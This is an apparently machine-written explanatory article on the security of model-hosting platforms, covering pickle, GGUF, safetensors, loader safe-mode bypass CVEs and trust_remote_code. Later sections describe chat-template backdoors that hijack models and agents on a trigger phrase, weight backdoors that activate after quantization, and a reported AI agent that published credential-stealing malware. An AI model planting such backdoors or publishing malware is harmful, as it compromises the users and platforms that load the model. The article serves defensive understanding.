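# Security of Platforms That Host and Run Untrusted AI Models and Code

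## What model-hosting platforms run, and why that exposes them

A model-hosting platform is an online service that stores machine-learning models from third parties. Many also convert, preview, build or run these models. A model consists of weights, which are numbers produced by training, and a description of how to combine them into a working program. The description may be a plain settings file or program code. If it is code, a platform that opens the model may run a stranger's program on machines that also hold other customers' work and the platform's own keys.

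### Kinds of platform

The best-known kind of hosting platform is the public hub, a catalogue from which anyone can download models, such as Hugging Face's Hub or Google's Kaggle Models. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder of files that usually keeps a version history. Some hubs store very little themselves. PyTorch Hub, for example, leaves the models on the code-sharing site GitHub and uses a short script in each repository to fetch and assemble them, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025).

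Hosted inference services, such as Replicate and Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints, run a trained model for the customer and return its answers over the internet. Other services host whole programs. Hugging Face's Spaces run small demonstration applications that users have written around a model, and Kaggle Notebooks let users write code in a browser and run it on Kaggle's machines. Serverless GPU services, such as Modal and RunPod, take arbitrary code from the customer, run it on an available graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning) and bill for the time.

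One company often offers several of these at once, and Hugging Face offers most of them. Digregorio and colleagues put its Hub at over 2.1 million models in 2025. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of its public model repositories and counted 3,273,389 as of 26 November 2026. The platform also holds more than 500,000 datasets and a million applications, and has over 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), who announced its sale to the chipmaker Nvidia for $12.93 billion in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. As of 4 December 2026, the sale still needed regulatory clearance, and Nvidia aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relays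 a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

### Terms for the machinery underneath

The attack surface of a system is every point at which an outsider can feed it input or run code that might make it misbehave. It includes both an upload form and the program that later reads the uploaded file. A trust boundary is a line in a system where incoming data or code should be checked before it is trusted. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, place such boundaries between the contributors who make models, the maintainers of the platform and the users who load the models. They observe that each group relies on another to do the checking. Users trust the platform's defaults, maintainers trust contributors to publish safely,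 and contributors count on the platform to isolate and verify what they publish.

When a check fails, the worst common result is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine. The damage depends on where that machine is.

Platforms usually run a customer's program inside a container, a process that the operating system isolates from other processes. All containers on one machine still share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Sharing a kernel lets containers start fast and cost little, but it also means that a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container.

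Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running containers on many machines. A pod is one or more containers that run together, a node is the machine they run on, and a cluster is the set of nodes that Kubernetes manages as a whole. An attacker inside one pod has access to that pod's workload. An attacker who controls the node can read every pod on it, and one with administrator rights over the cluster can read nearly everything on every node.

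Programs in a cluster use credentials to prove their identity. By default, Kubernetes places a service-account token in each pod, a piece of signed text that the program inside can present to the cluster's control interface. The token's permissions depend on the rights the operator has given the account, which may be almost none or far too many. Cloud providers similarly supply temporary credentials for each machine through the instance metadata service, an address that programs on the machine can query. This spares engineers from copying long-lived keys into files, but unless the operator blocks access to the address, a program that a stranger uploaded can request the credentials too.

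### The life of one upload

Suppose a researcher designs a new kind of language model and wants other people to try it. The researcher publishes a repository with several gigabytes of weights, a settings file and a few Python files that define the new design, along with a separate demonstration application.

| Step | Whose code runs | On whose machine | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
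| Upload | The uploader's client program and the platform's storage software | The uploader's, then the platform's | The uploader's access token |
| Scan | The platform's scanners | A worker (a machine process that handles uploads) | Whatever the worker needs to read files and record results |
| Preview or conversion | The platform's loader, plus any code in the file that the loader runs | A worker | The worker's storage keys and service-account token, perhaps the node's cloud credentials |
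| Build | The uploader's installation steps and the outside packages they bring in | The platform's build machine | Keys for storing the finished application |
| Load | The loader, plus the model's own Python files if the user allows them | The platform's GPU machine | Everything open to the process that loads the model |
| Serving | The serving software, the model's code and the demonstration application | The platform's GPU machine | Keys to private weights, and secrets the application's owner has stored |
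| Download | The downloader's client program, then a loader | The downloader's | The downloader's own tokens, cloud keys and files |

The weak point during upload is the access token, a long secret string used in place of a password, because anyone who has it can publish under the researcher's name. None of the researcher's code runs yet at this stage.

Some platforms then scan the uploaded files. Hugging Face checks every file with the antivirus program ClamAV, lists suspicious modules in pickle files (a Python format whose loading can run code), looks for credentials left in by accident, and runs two commercial scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog. Digregorio and colleagues note that Kaggle does not publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of contributed models. Scanners usually read files without running them, which is safer but still carries some risk, because a program that parses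 hostile input can itself have flaws.

A platform can first run untrusted code when it previews or converts an uploaded file. To convert a weights file to a safer format, the platform has to open the original with a loader, the library code that turns a stored file into objects in memory. If the original format can carry instructions, they run on the platform's worker before any user clicks on anything. Datasets pass through similar workers, and a malicious dataset gave an intruder code execution in July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

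Unlike a plain model, a demonstration application needs a build step. The uploader supplies a list of packages to install and often instructions for building the whole container. By design, the build machine runs the uploader's commands and the installation code of every listed package, whose authors may be unknown to both the platform and the uploader.

Loading a model can also run the uploader's code. Siddiq and colleagues show how this happens in transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models. If the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, the library downloads the Python files in the repository and imports them, and their code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user runs. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open model, so people load mainstream models this way too.

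Once the model is serving, the platform is exposed to the model's users as well as its uploader. Users send text, images or files, which the serving software has to parse while it has access to the weights.

A platform loses control of a copy of a model once someone downloads it. Düzgün's scan found five malicious repositories on Hugging Face, which had disabled all of them by 29 November 2026. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a file identical to one from those repositories was still available that day from Ollama, another public source of models, where its page showed 173 downloads.

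### Why the attack surface is large

The case for an unusually large attack surface has five premises, and they are not equally strong.

Some models need custom code to run. Early neural networks used standard layers that a settings file could describe in full. Newer designs bring their own attention mechanisms or preprocessing, which every user would have to rebuild by hand without the accompanying code. Siddiq and colleagues found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other hubs. (It was 100% on PyTorch Hub and on OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, but those have only 26 and 16 repositories.) The low percentage on Hugging Face is less reassuring because it excludes weights files that contain code, which are a separate route, and because an attacker needs only the platform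 and its users to support custom code, even if few models use it. The number of new Hugging Face repositories with such code also rose from double digits a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

Hosted notebooks and serverless GPU services run this code on their own machines, because that is the service they offer. With a pure catalogue such as PyTorch Hub, the code runs on the user's computer, so a malicious model harms only the user. Hugging Face's platform started as a catalogue and now also hosts a million applications, so it carries both risks.

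Customers share those machines, mostly because GPUs are expensive. A demonstration that ten people visit in a day leaves its GPU idle nearly all the time, so the operator runs other customers' work on it. The premise of sharing varies more from product to product than the others, because many services will rent a customer a whole machine at a higher price. Where customers do share, security depends heavily on the isolation between them. Digregorio and colleagues describe Kaggle's security as relying primarily on the isolation of its notebook environment and on standard model formats.

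Processes that handle users' files on these platforms have useful credentials within reach, largely because their work requires them. A process that previews a dataset needs credentials to fetch the dataset and store the result, and the node it runs on has its own identity. An operator can limit what those credentials give access to, but cannot remove them altogether without stopping the service. In the July 2026 case, according to Elastic, the secrets the intruder could reach included some in the environment settings of the worker's pod.

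The last premise is that anyone can upload, at a scale that rules out human review. Siddiq and colleagues report thousands of new models a day and call manual review impractical. The Hub's growth supports their figure, since it went from about 2.1 million models in January 2026, the date they give, to 3.27 million in late November, or roughly 3,500 a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 580 hours a day, or some 73 people on eight-hour shifts. A company with a $12.9 billion price tag could pay for that, but ten minutes is too short to understand an unfamiliar Python module, let alone several gigabytes of model weights. Owners can also change a repository after it has passed review, and the datasets and applications would need reviewers as well.

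Checking is largely automatic, and removal comes after publication. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November 2026. An AI agent with a fresh account published a credential-stealing program presented as a language model. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another supposed model that contained no weights, and the platform showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and the security firm JFrog, which had found them, saw no sign of a real victim. The response was quick, but the repositories were public until then. The platform enforces its content rules less consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company removed one model whose maker advertised it for cyberattacks but left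 similar ones up.

There is little evidence of how common malicious models are. Düzgün looked for particular tricks in GGUF files, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, and found them in five repositories out of 3.27 million. That count is a minimum for those tricks, not an estimate of everything harmful on the Hub.

### Package registries and ordinary clouds

Model-hosting platforms are not the only services that distribute or run untrusted code. Package registries such as npm and PyPI, the public catalogues of JavaScript and Python libraries, let anyone publish code that strangers then run. Build services run whatever code their customers commit. Cloud providers have spent two decades isolating tenants (customers whose work runs on the same infrastructure) from each other. Newer registries have the problem too. The Next Web (2026) compares malicious models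 on Hugging Face with malicious add-ons for AI agents on ClawHub, and attributes both to developers' trust in shared repositories.

Large model platforms both run strangers' code and distribute it to the public, a combination less common than either activity alone. A package registry distributes strangers' code but normally has no need to run it, while a cloud provider runs customers' code but does not usually distribute it to millions of others. Because a large model platform does both, one upload can attack both the operator and the public. The combination is not new, since GitHub hosts code and also runs it in its build service. That precedent does not mean the exposure is small, but it does mean that a good part of the remedy already exists and that platforms can borrow it.

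GPUs are one of the differences that limit what model-hosting platforms can borrow from ordinary web hosting. A container that uses a GPU must go through its driver, a large, complicated piece of software that runs partly in the host's kernel and that ordinary web applications never touch. This gives hostile code more to attack and makes some of the stronger forms of isolation harder to apply.

Model files are also very large, and people cannot read them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, or about 11 gigabytes each on average. The hidden Windows program in two of Düzgün's five models took up 11.47 megabytes, around a thousandth of that. Reviewers can compare two versions of source code line by line, but they have no comparable check for weights, because every number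 may legitimately have changed between versions.

People who install a package know that they are installing software, but many think of a model as data, like a photograph or a spreadsheet. Siddiq and colleagues read over 600 developer discussions of the options that permit remote code and found persistent confusion about what those options do. These developers had noticed the options and written about them, so the sample may well understate the confusion among everyone else. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that reassuring names and claims in a product's documentation strongly shape how safe users feel.

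### Who can be harmed

The most obvious victims are the people who download a model. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of Düzgün's five models in total by 27 November 2026. At most that many people were affected, because one person may download a file several times. Many of them will never have run the hidden program. For those who did, it exposed whatever their computer could access, which for a developer often includes an employer's cloud account.

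If hostile code escapes its container, it can access other customers' workloads on the same machine, including their prompts, outputs and stored secrets. Those customers can be harmed without having downloaded anything or made a mistake.

An attacker who compromises one worker could use it to reach the rest of the platform. An attacker with the platform's publishing credentials could alter models that people already trust, making previously safe files dangerous to anyone who downloads them. Hugging Face found no evidence that models were altered this way in July 2026.

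Owners of private weights and data have perhaps the most to lose per file. By Huang's count, more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, which stores both public and private repositories. A private model may have cost millions of dollars to train, and a private dataset may contain medical records or customer correspondence. Owners can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but they have no similar way to invalidate copied weights or records.

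## Model files that carry code

A model's file format largely determines whether an untrusted model can run code on the machine that opens it. Digregorio and colleagues sort formats by how they represent the model and how much of it they hold. A code-based format stores instructions for rebuilding the model's objects, and these instructions run when the file is loaded. A data-based format describes the model, for example as a list of layers and their sizes, and the loader builds the model from that description. A self-contained file has everything a program needs to restore the model in a single call. Other files hold only weights, so the user has to get the code that defines the model from another source.

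Whether a file holds only weights or a complete model is independent of whether its format is based on code or data. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, by default writes even bare weights in a code-based format, while the Keras library stores complete models in a format that is mostly data. Digregorio and colleagues point out that weights-only files shift some of the risk to the model code, which the user must get separately. If that code comes from an unverified source, the user is again running untrusted code.

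### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch made pickle its official format in 2018, which effectively made it the industry standard.

A pickle file is a program for a small virtual machine inside Python. The program consists of one-byte instructions called opcodes, some of which take an argument. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, where opcodes add and remove items at the top. It executes each opcode once, in order, and has no loops, conditions or arithmetic of its own. The danger comes almost entirely from opcodes that import Python functions and call them.

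The following 21-byte program is a complete and harmless pickle file.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names `math` and `factorial` | Imports Python's `math` module and fetches its factorial function | the function |
| BININT1, with the value 5 | Adds the number 5 | the function, 5 |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the 5 as a list of arguments | the function, (5) |
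| REDUCE | Removes both items, calls the function with the argument and adds the result | 120 |
| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top item | empty |

Python calculated the number 120 while loading the file, which doesn't contain that number but does contain a function's name and an instruction for the machine to call it. The machine treats all functions alike, so if the file instead names Python's function for passing commands to the operating system and supplies a command as the argument, loading the file runs that command with all the permissions of the program that opened it.

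*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts pickle's sensitive opcodes into those that import, those that call and those that alter existing objects. The altering opcodes usually just fill in lists and dictionaries, but they can also change objects outside the model. One attack in the paper changes the table in which Python looks up numbered imports, so that a harmless-looking number leads to a dangerous function. This makes the attack harder to detect for scanners that search a file for suspicious names.

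Pickle can call functions when it loads a file because many Python objects cannot be saved as a plain copy of their contents. An object may depend on an open file or on GPU memory, for example, and must then be rebuilt. Python therefore lets the author of a class write a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle stores both, and the machine that loads the file calls the function. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a harmless model that calls a function to read its weights from another file. It could not load if pickle were unable to call functions. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but no patch can remove it without also removing much of what people use pickle for. A loader can restrict which functions a file may call, but it will then reject some legitimate models.

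A file's name does not reliably show whether it contains pickle. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways that ordinary model-loading functions in five software libraries end up running pickle, often after unpacking an archive or decompressing a file. Conversely, among 1,266 files with suspicious extensions but no valid result from Hugging Face's scanner, Qin and colleagues found 580 that did not need pickle.

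### Other ways to carry code

Keras saves a model as a ZIP archive whose main part, `config.json`, lists the layers and their settings. The Lambda layer is the one large exception to this data-based design. It lets a developer insert any Python expression into a network, such as one that rescales the inputs, without writing a new layer class. Keras stores the expression as bytecode, the compiled form of Python, and a loader that accepts the bytecode will run it. Keras's safe mode, on by default, is meant to block this.

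Plain JSON can have a similar effect. It has no instructions, but it can contain the name of a function, and a loader may import and call any function named in the file. Digregorio and colleagues found such flaws in Keras and in Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. They conclude that the way these loaders process JSON makes it behave like a code-based format.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can save a model as a computation graph, a network of operations on data. The graph is itself a program, even though the format, SavedModel, contains no Python. Some TensorFlow operations read and write files or use the network, and Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others showing that an attacker can abuse these operations when the model runs. The harm may therefore occur at the first request rather than when the model is loaded.

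Sources disagree about whether SavedModel and HDF5, the container that older Keras models use, are safe from arbitrary code. The documentation of a rival format, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, marks both as safe, in a comparison that its author calls personal and probably biased. Digregorio and colleagues put both in the group where arbitrary code execution is possible by design. They are right about Keras models in HDF5, which can have Lambda layers inside an otherwise passive container. Whether they are right about SavedModel depends on whether access to files and the network counts as running arbitrary code. For a hosting platform, it seems better to assume that it does, since a program that can write files can often write one that another program will run. Kellas and colleagues note, however, that nobody has observed a real attack through SavedModel. ONNX, a format for moving models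 between frameworks, reduces the risk by limiting graphs to a fixed set of operations, although outside libraries can extend the set.

Some repositories include Python files. A repository's `config.json` can name a file and a class that define the model, and if the user has allowed remote code, the transformers library imports them. Importing a Python file executes its top-level statements, so the code can run before the loader has read any weights. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from repositories with custom code across five hubs. They traced which files loading a model could trigger and found 67,009, just over half.

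Chat templates are the least obvious way for a model file to carry code. A language model takes one continuous sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) as input, with no built-in way to tell who is speaking. A chat template converts a conversation into the format used in the model's training, with markers that separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. Most templates use Jinja2, a language that mixes fixed text with expressions. A typical template loops over the messages, writes a marker before each one, and adds a description of any available tools. The software that serves the model runs the template on every request.

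In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) modified ordinary chat templates to insert a hidden instruction before the operator's own whenever the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and did not alter the weights. They tested it on eighteen models and four serving programs. When the phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and in a separate test the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The researchers found no measurable loss of quality when the phrase was absent.

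They also tested models that act as agents, using tools to complete tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the altered template got two models to carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases. A third model did so in only 19% of cases, but the researchers attribute this to trouble executing tasks, since the model did not explicitly refuse.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to replace pickle for storing weights. A model's weights consist of tensors, which are grids of numbers, and a safetensors file holds these and a description of them. The file has three parts:

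- The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header. It is an unsigned 64-bit integer with the least significant byte first.
- The next N bytes are the header, which is JSON text. For each tensor it gives a name, the type of number, the shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. It may also include a section of free-form notes, in which every value has to be a string.
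- The rest of the file is the raw tensor data. The positions in the header count from the start of this part.

For example, a tensor with 2 rows and 3 columns of 32-bit numbers takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. If it comes first, it begins at position 0 and ends at 24. The next tensor must begin at 24, because tensors may not overlap or have gaps between them. If the last tensor ends at position E, the file must be exactly 8 + N + E bytes long. The header is limited to 100 megabytes, which prevents a hostile file from tying up the loader with an enormous one.

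The Safetensors format cannot express an import or a function call, so the loader has nothing to execute. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. This is a fair description of the design, but the loader could still have bugs that a hostile file exploits. The loader's small size reduces this risk. Hugging Face counted about 400 lines of code in it, compared with 210,000 in the HDF5 library.

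The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports no high-severity flaws, but it found that the loader failed to check for extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second file to produce a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once, which two programs might read as two different models. The ban on gaps and unclaimed bytes is meant to prevent this. Two consultants did the review in one week, which is long enough to find obvious mistakes in a small library but cannot prove that none remain.

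The format cannot prevent every problem. The loader does not check the numbers in a file, which may include infinities or invalid values that spoil a calculation. The format forbids duplicate names in the header, but Hugging Face warns that some other programs may accept them. Two loaders could then read the same file differently.

Converting older models is a more immediate concern for a platform, because the converter normally has to load the pickle first, which can run hostile code. Dahlgren and colleagues warned of this risk in the library's own conversion tool for PyTorch models.

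### GGUF

GGUF puts everything in one file, which ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification from the open-source project behind the format, lays out as follows.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Opening, 24 bytes | The letters GGUF, the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named entries such as the model's architecture, author and licence, and usually its chat template |
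| Tensor list | The name, dimensions, number type and position of each tensor |
| Padding | Zero bytes up to the next multiple of the alignment, which is 32 unless the metadata sets another value |
| Tensor data | The weights, with each tensor starting at a multiple of the alignment |

A GGUF file identifies its model's architecture only by name, such as `llama`, so the program that runs the model must already have the code for that architecture. The format can describe a whole model in one file without including any Python, but a new architecture will not work until someone adds support for it to the program. Repositories with custom Python files avoid that wait by having each user run the model designer's code.

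A GGUF file stores the chat template in its metadata, under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. Volunteers create most GGUF files by quantizing a published model (storing its weights with less precision to save space), and any of them could change the template. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories, but only 3,130 distinct templates. A small team could review that many by reading them, which isn't possible with the weights.

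A GGUF file can also hold bytes that no loader reads. The specification gives the start of each tensor, and the tensor's size follows from its dimensions and number type, but the file doesn't have to end after the last tensor. A loader that follows the positions in the tensor list will ignore anything after it. These extra bytes do nothing by themselves, but another program can extract and run them. The space is large enough for a program like the one Düzgün found hidden in two GGUF models.

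### Where data and code overlap

Qin and colleagues class GGUF as a data-based format, while Fogel and colleagues call the template inside it an executable program. Both are right because a GGUF file can hold data and code. The risk to the host machine depends on what the template can do when it runs. A well-restricted Jinja2 engine lets it produce text and little else. Without that restriction, a template may be able to access Python itself, as researchers showed in 2024 with the serving library llama-cpp-python, whose developers have since fixed the flaw.

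Restricting the engine does not stop the hidden instructions that Fogel and colleagues used, because those are ordinary text. A platform should therefore treat templates as code when deciding what to review. Templates are readable, so someone who downloads a model can compare its template line by line with the original maker's. But many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms.

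A repository with safetensors weights is still unsafe if its configuration names a hostile Python file and the user allows remote code. The Python file runs however the weights are stored, and it can load a pickle of its own. Siddiq and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, over the files that loading could trigger. On Hugging Face, about 65% of the weaknesses that Semgrep sorted by type involved loading untrusted serialized data, the category that includes pickle. These findings indicate risky coding habits more than attacks, and Semgrep flagged something in only 4.6% of the repositories with custom code. Repositories may also keep an old pickle file next to the safetensors version for compatibility, and a program that loads the old file is still exposed to the risks of pickle.

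Weights can be harmful without containing any code. For example, an attacker who controls training can teach a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears, and then to write insecure software. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack that worked on three language models, in which the model appears harmless at full precision and misbehaves only after conversion to GGUF's compressed number types. No file format can prevent this, because the harm is in the values of the weights.

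### How much of the hub still uses pickle

In the newest measurement, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files across 929 of the repositories (9.3%). Publishers of these repositories included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

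Earlier figures are much higher. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of open models used pickle in 2023. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Their sample included old repositories as well as new ones, and they identified formats by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues relied on scan results and further checks. The fall from 44.9% to 9.3% therefore overstates how fast the hub as a whole is changing. New popular models probably do use pickle much less, but the older files remain available.

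Kellas and colleagues found that downloads of repositories containing pickle files rose to over 2.1 billion a month by March 2025. *PickleFuzzer* gives a figure of 500 million for two years earlier. About 1.7 billion of the 2025 downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of those users may never have opened the pickle file. Repositories with pickle and no safetensors version still accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month, and their users had no safer file to choose there.

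As with custom Python files, a low share of pickle files does little to protect a platform, because a single malicious upload can compromise any worker that opens it. Refusing the format would end that risk but would also exclude older models and the tools that depend on them.

Some developers have another reason to keep pickle, which is that it writes large files faster than safetensors. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared the two formats on 11 models. Pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times faster to write for files of about a gigabyte or more. This matters during training, when developers regularly save copies of a large model in case the run fails. For the largest model tested, pickle was up to 7.84 seconds faster per copy. Safetensors was 1.24 to 1.87 times faster to read for all 11 models, which suits a published model that people save once and load many times.

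Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face Hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch can save models in this format. If PyTorch made safetensors its default, developers would no longer create pickle files just by using the standard save function.

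## Loading settings that promise safety

Many model files can carry code, so the libraries that load them offer safe-loading settings meant to stop that code from running. These settings should make the loader either open an untrusted file without running code from it or refuse the file. The best-known examples are `weights_only` in PyTorch, `safe_mode` in Keras and `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's libraries. The safe choice is on for the first two and off for the last.

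Safe-loading settings can fail in three ways. If the user chose the unsafe value, the loader runs code in the file by design, so an attacker doesn't need a flaw. If the user chose the safe value, a flaw in the loader may still let a file bypass it, often by a route the setting doesn't cover. Finally, if the parser has a memory error, a malformed file can corrupt the loading program without calling any forbidden function, whichever value the user chose.

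### How frameworks and hubs compare

Digregorio and colleagues compared the documented loading methods of five popular frameworks: Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn (for traditional machine learning) and XGBoost (which builds models from decision trees). All five have at least one method that limits what a file can do, but each limit has a drawback for the user.

| Framework | More restrictive option | What the user gives up | Option that can run code by design |
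|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | `safe_mode=True`, or weights alone | Custom layers that the user has not registered, or the model's structure | `safe_mode=False` |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoints | The model's structure, which needs separate code | SavedModel |
| PyTorch | `weights_only=True` | The model's structure, which needs separate code | `weights_only=False` |
| scikit-learn | Skops or ONNX | Time to review unfamiliar types (Skops), or support for many kinds of model (ONNX) | Pickle and related formats |
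| XGBoost | JSON | Some settings needed to resume training | Pickle |

Only Keras and Skops advertise security and also restore a complete model from one file, so the researchers searched those two for flaws.

In a comparison of five hubs, only the Hugging Face Hub documented any scanning of uploads. TensorFlow Hub, now part of Kaggle Models, and Keras Hub rely on the file format for safety. This gives TensorFlow Hub little protection because its standard format is SavedModel, which TensorFlow's developers describe as insecure for untrusted models. PyTorch Hub does not automatically check the code it fetches.

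### PyTorch's weights_only

With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch still runs the pickle program in a file but allows only a short list of functions and classes. According to the comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the list includes the functions that rebuild tensors and a few simple containers, and users can add classes they consider safe. The setting appeared in PyTorch 1.13 in November 2022 and became the default in version 2.6.

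The change of default stopped some legitimate files from loading. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that plain weights should load as before, but complete saved models fail, and users have to approve classes one by one to load files with other kinds of object. Kellas and colleagues measured the effect on 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that is not on PyTorch's list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

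A user whose model fails to load can turn `weights_only` off. PyTorch's error message mentions this option, with a warning to use it only for files from a trusted source. Some libraries turn the setting off for their users. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function because its models need functions that the setting blocks. One flair model has had over a million downloads. The researchers reviewed it by hand and judged it harmless, but the setting doesn't protect the people who load it, and they may not know that.

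CVE-2025-32434 (a CVE number publicly identifies a known software flaw) affected people who had turned `weights_only` on. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as vulnerable. The protection depended on every file passing through the restricted pickle reader, but PyTorch's loading function sent TorchScript files to a different loader. TorchScript is a format that stores a model as a program PyTorch can run without Python. Version 2.6.0 closes that route when `weights_only` is on. The advisory notes that PyTorch's official documentation considered the setting safe, so people who had followed PyTorch's security advice were exposed until that release.

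A later flaw was a memory error in the restricted reader. The reader did not check that certain opcodes for filling in dictionaries were acting on dictionaries, according to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*. It also did not compare the declared size of a tensor's data with the amount in the file. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. A stricter list of permitted functions would not have helped, because the reader mishandled operations that it allowed.

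### Keras's safe_mode and the six flaws

Keras added `safe_mode` in version 2.13 to block the bytecode in Lambda layers, on the assumption that these layers were the only way a Keras file could run arbitrary code.

CVE-2025-1550, which Digregorio and colleagues discovered, disproved this assumption. The `config.json` in a Keras file gives the module and class name of each layer, and Keras imported whatever the file named. If the name belonged to an ordinary Python function, Keras made no further checks and called the function with arguments from the part of the file that describes how layers connect. An attacker could therefore run commands without putting any bytecode in the file. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw by restricting imports to a list of trusted modules, most of them its own.

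The researchers then got around that fix using functions inside Keras. One internal function could switch safe mode off during loading, and another could then load a second model without protection. JFrog researcher Andrey Polkovnichenko independently reported part of the problem, an internal function that could download arbitrary files.

Skops instead lists the unfamiliar types in a file and refuses to load the file until the user has approved them. This depends on the user's judgement and on Skops showing them what it will actually run. In two of the flaws, Skops checked one part of a name and used another, so even a careful reviewer would have approved something harmless while the loader called something else.

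All six flaws allowed an attacker's code to run, and their severity scores ranged from 7.3 to 8.7.

| Library | CVE | What got past the protection | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | Functions from any Python module, listed as layers | Version 3.9 restricts imports to trusted modules |
| Keras | CVE-2025-9906 and CVE-2025-8747 | Keras's own internal functions | Keras now accepts only its own saveable objects and blocks several internal functions |
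| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | Older HDF5 files, for which Keras silently ignored `safe_mode=True` | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to them |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | Attributes of approved objects that lead to Python's internals | Version 0.12.0 checks the real type and lists the attributes for review |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | A function whose displayed name differed from its real one | Version 0.12.0 requires the two to match |
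| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | Pickle files, which the tool for writing model descriptions opened without warning | Version 0.13.0 requires explicit permission |

Before this work, Keras's current file format and safe mode had no CVEs, and Skops had only one. This gave a false impression of safety, because Keras's developers had fixed an unsafe use of pickle in January 2025 without an advisory, and the bug-bounty site Huntr seems to have rejected a report of the same problem eleven months earlier. The researchers found their six flaws by reading the source code by hand.

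Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format by itself guarantees safe loading. The risk depends on how much a file can express and how strictly the loader checks it. Most of the fixes in Keras and Skops tightened those checks by restricting which names the loaders accept from a JSON file. The paper's evidence is strongest for formats that restore a complete model. It doesn't include tests of safetensors, which can express far less.

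### The trust_remote_code prompt

Hugging Face's diffusers library, for models that generate images, video and audio, can run Python files from a repository, as transformers can. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes the warning that users are supposed to see before this code runs. The loader reads the repository's configuration and, if it calls for custom code, stops with an error message. The message includes the file's name, a link to read it, and the setting that allows it to run, `trust_remote_code=True`.

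The prompt works only if the library detects every way a repository can supply code and asks the user before using any of them. In 2026, researchers found several cases where this failed.

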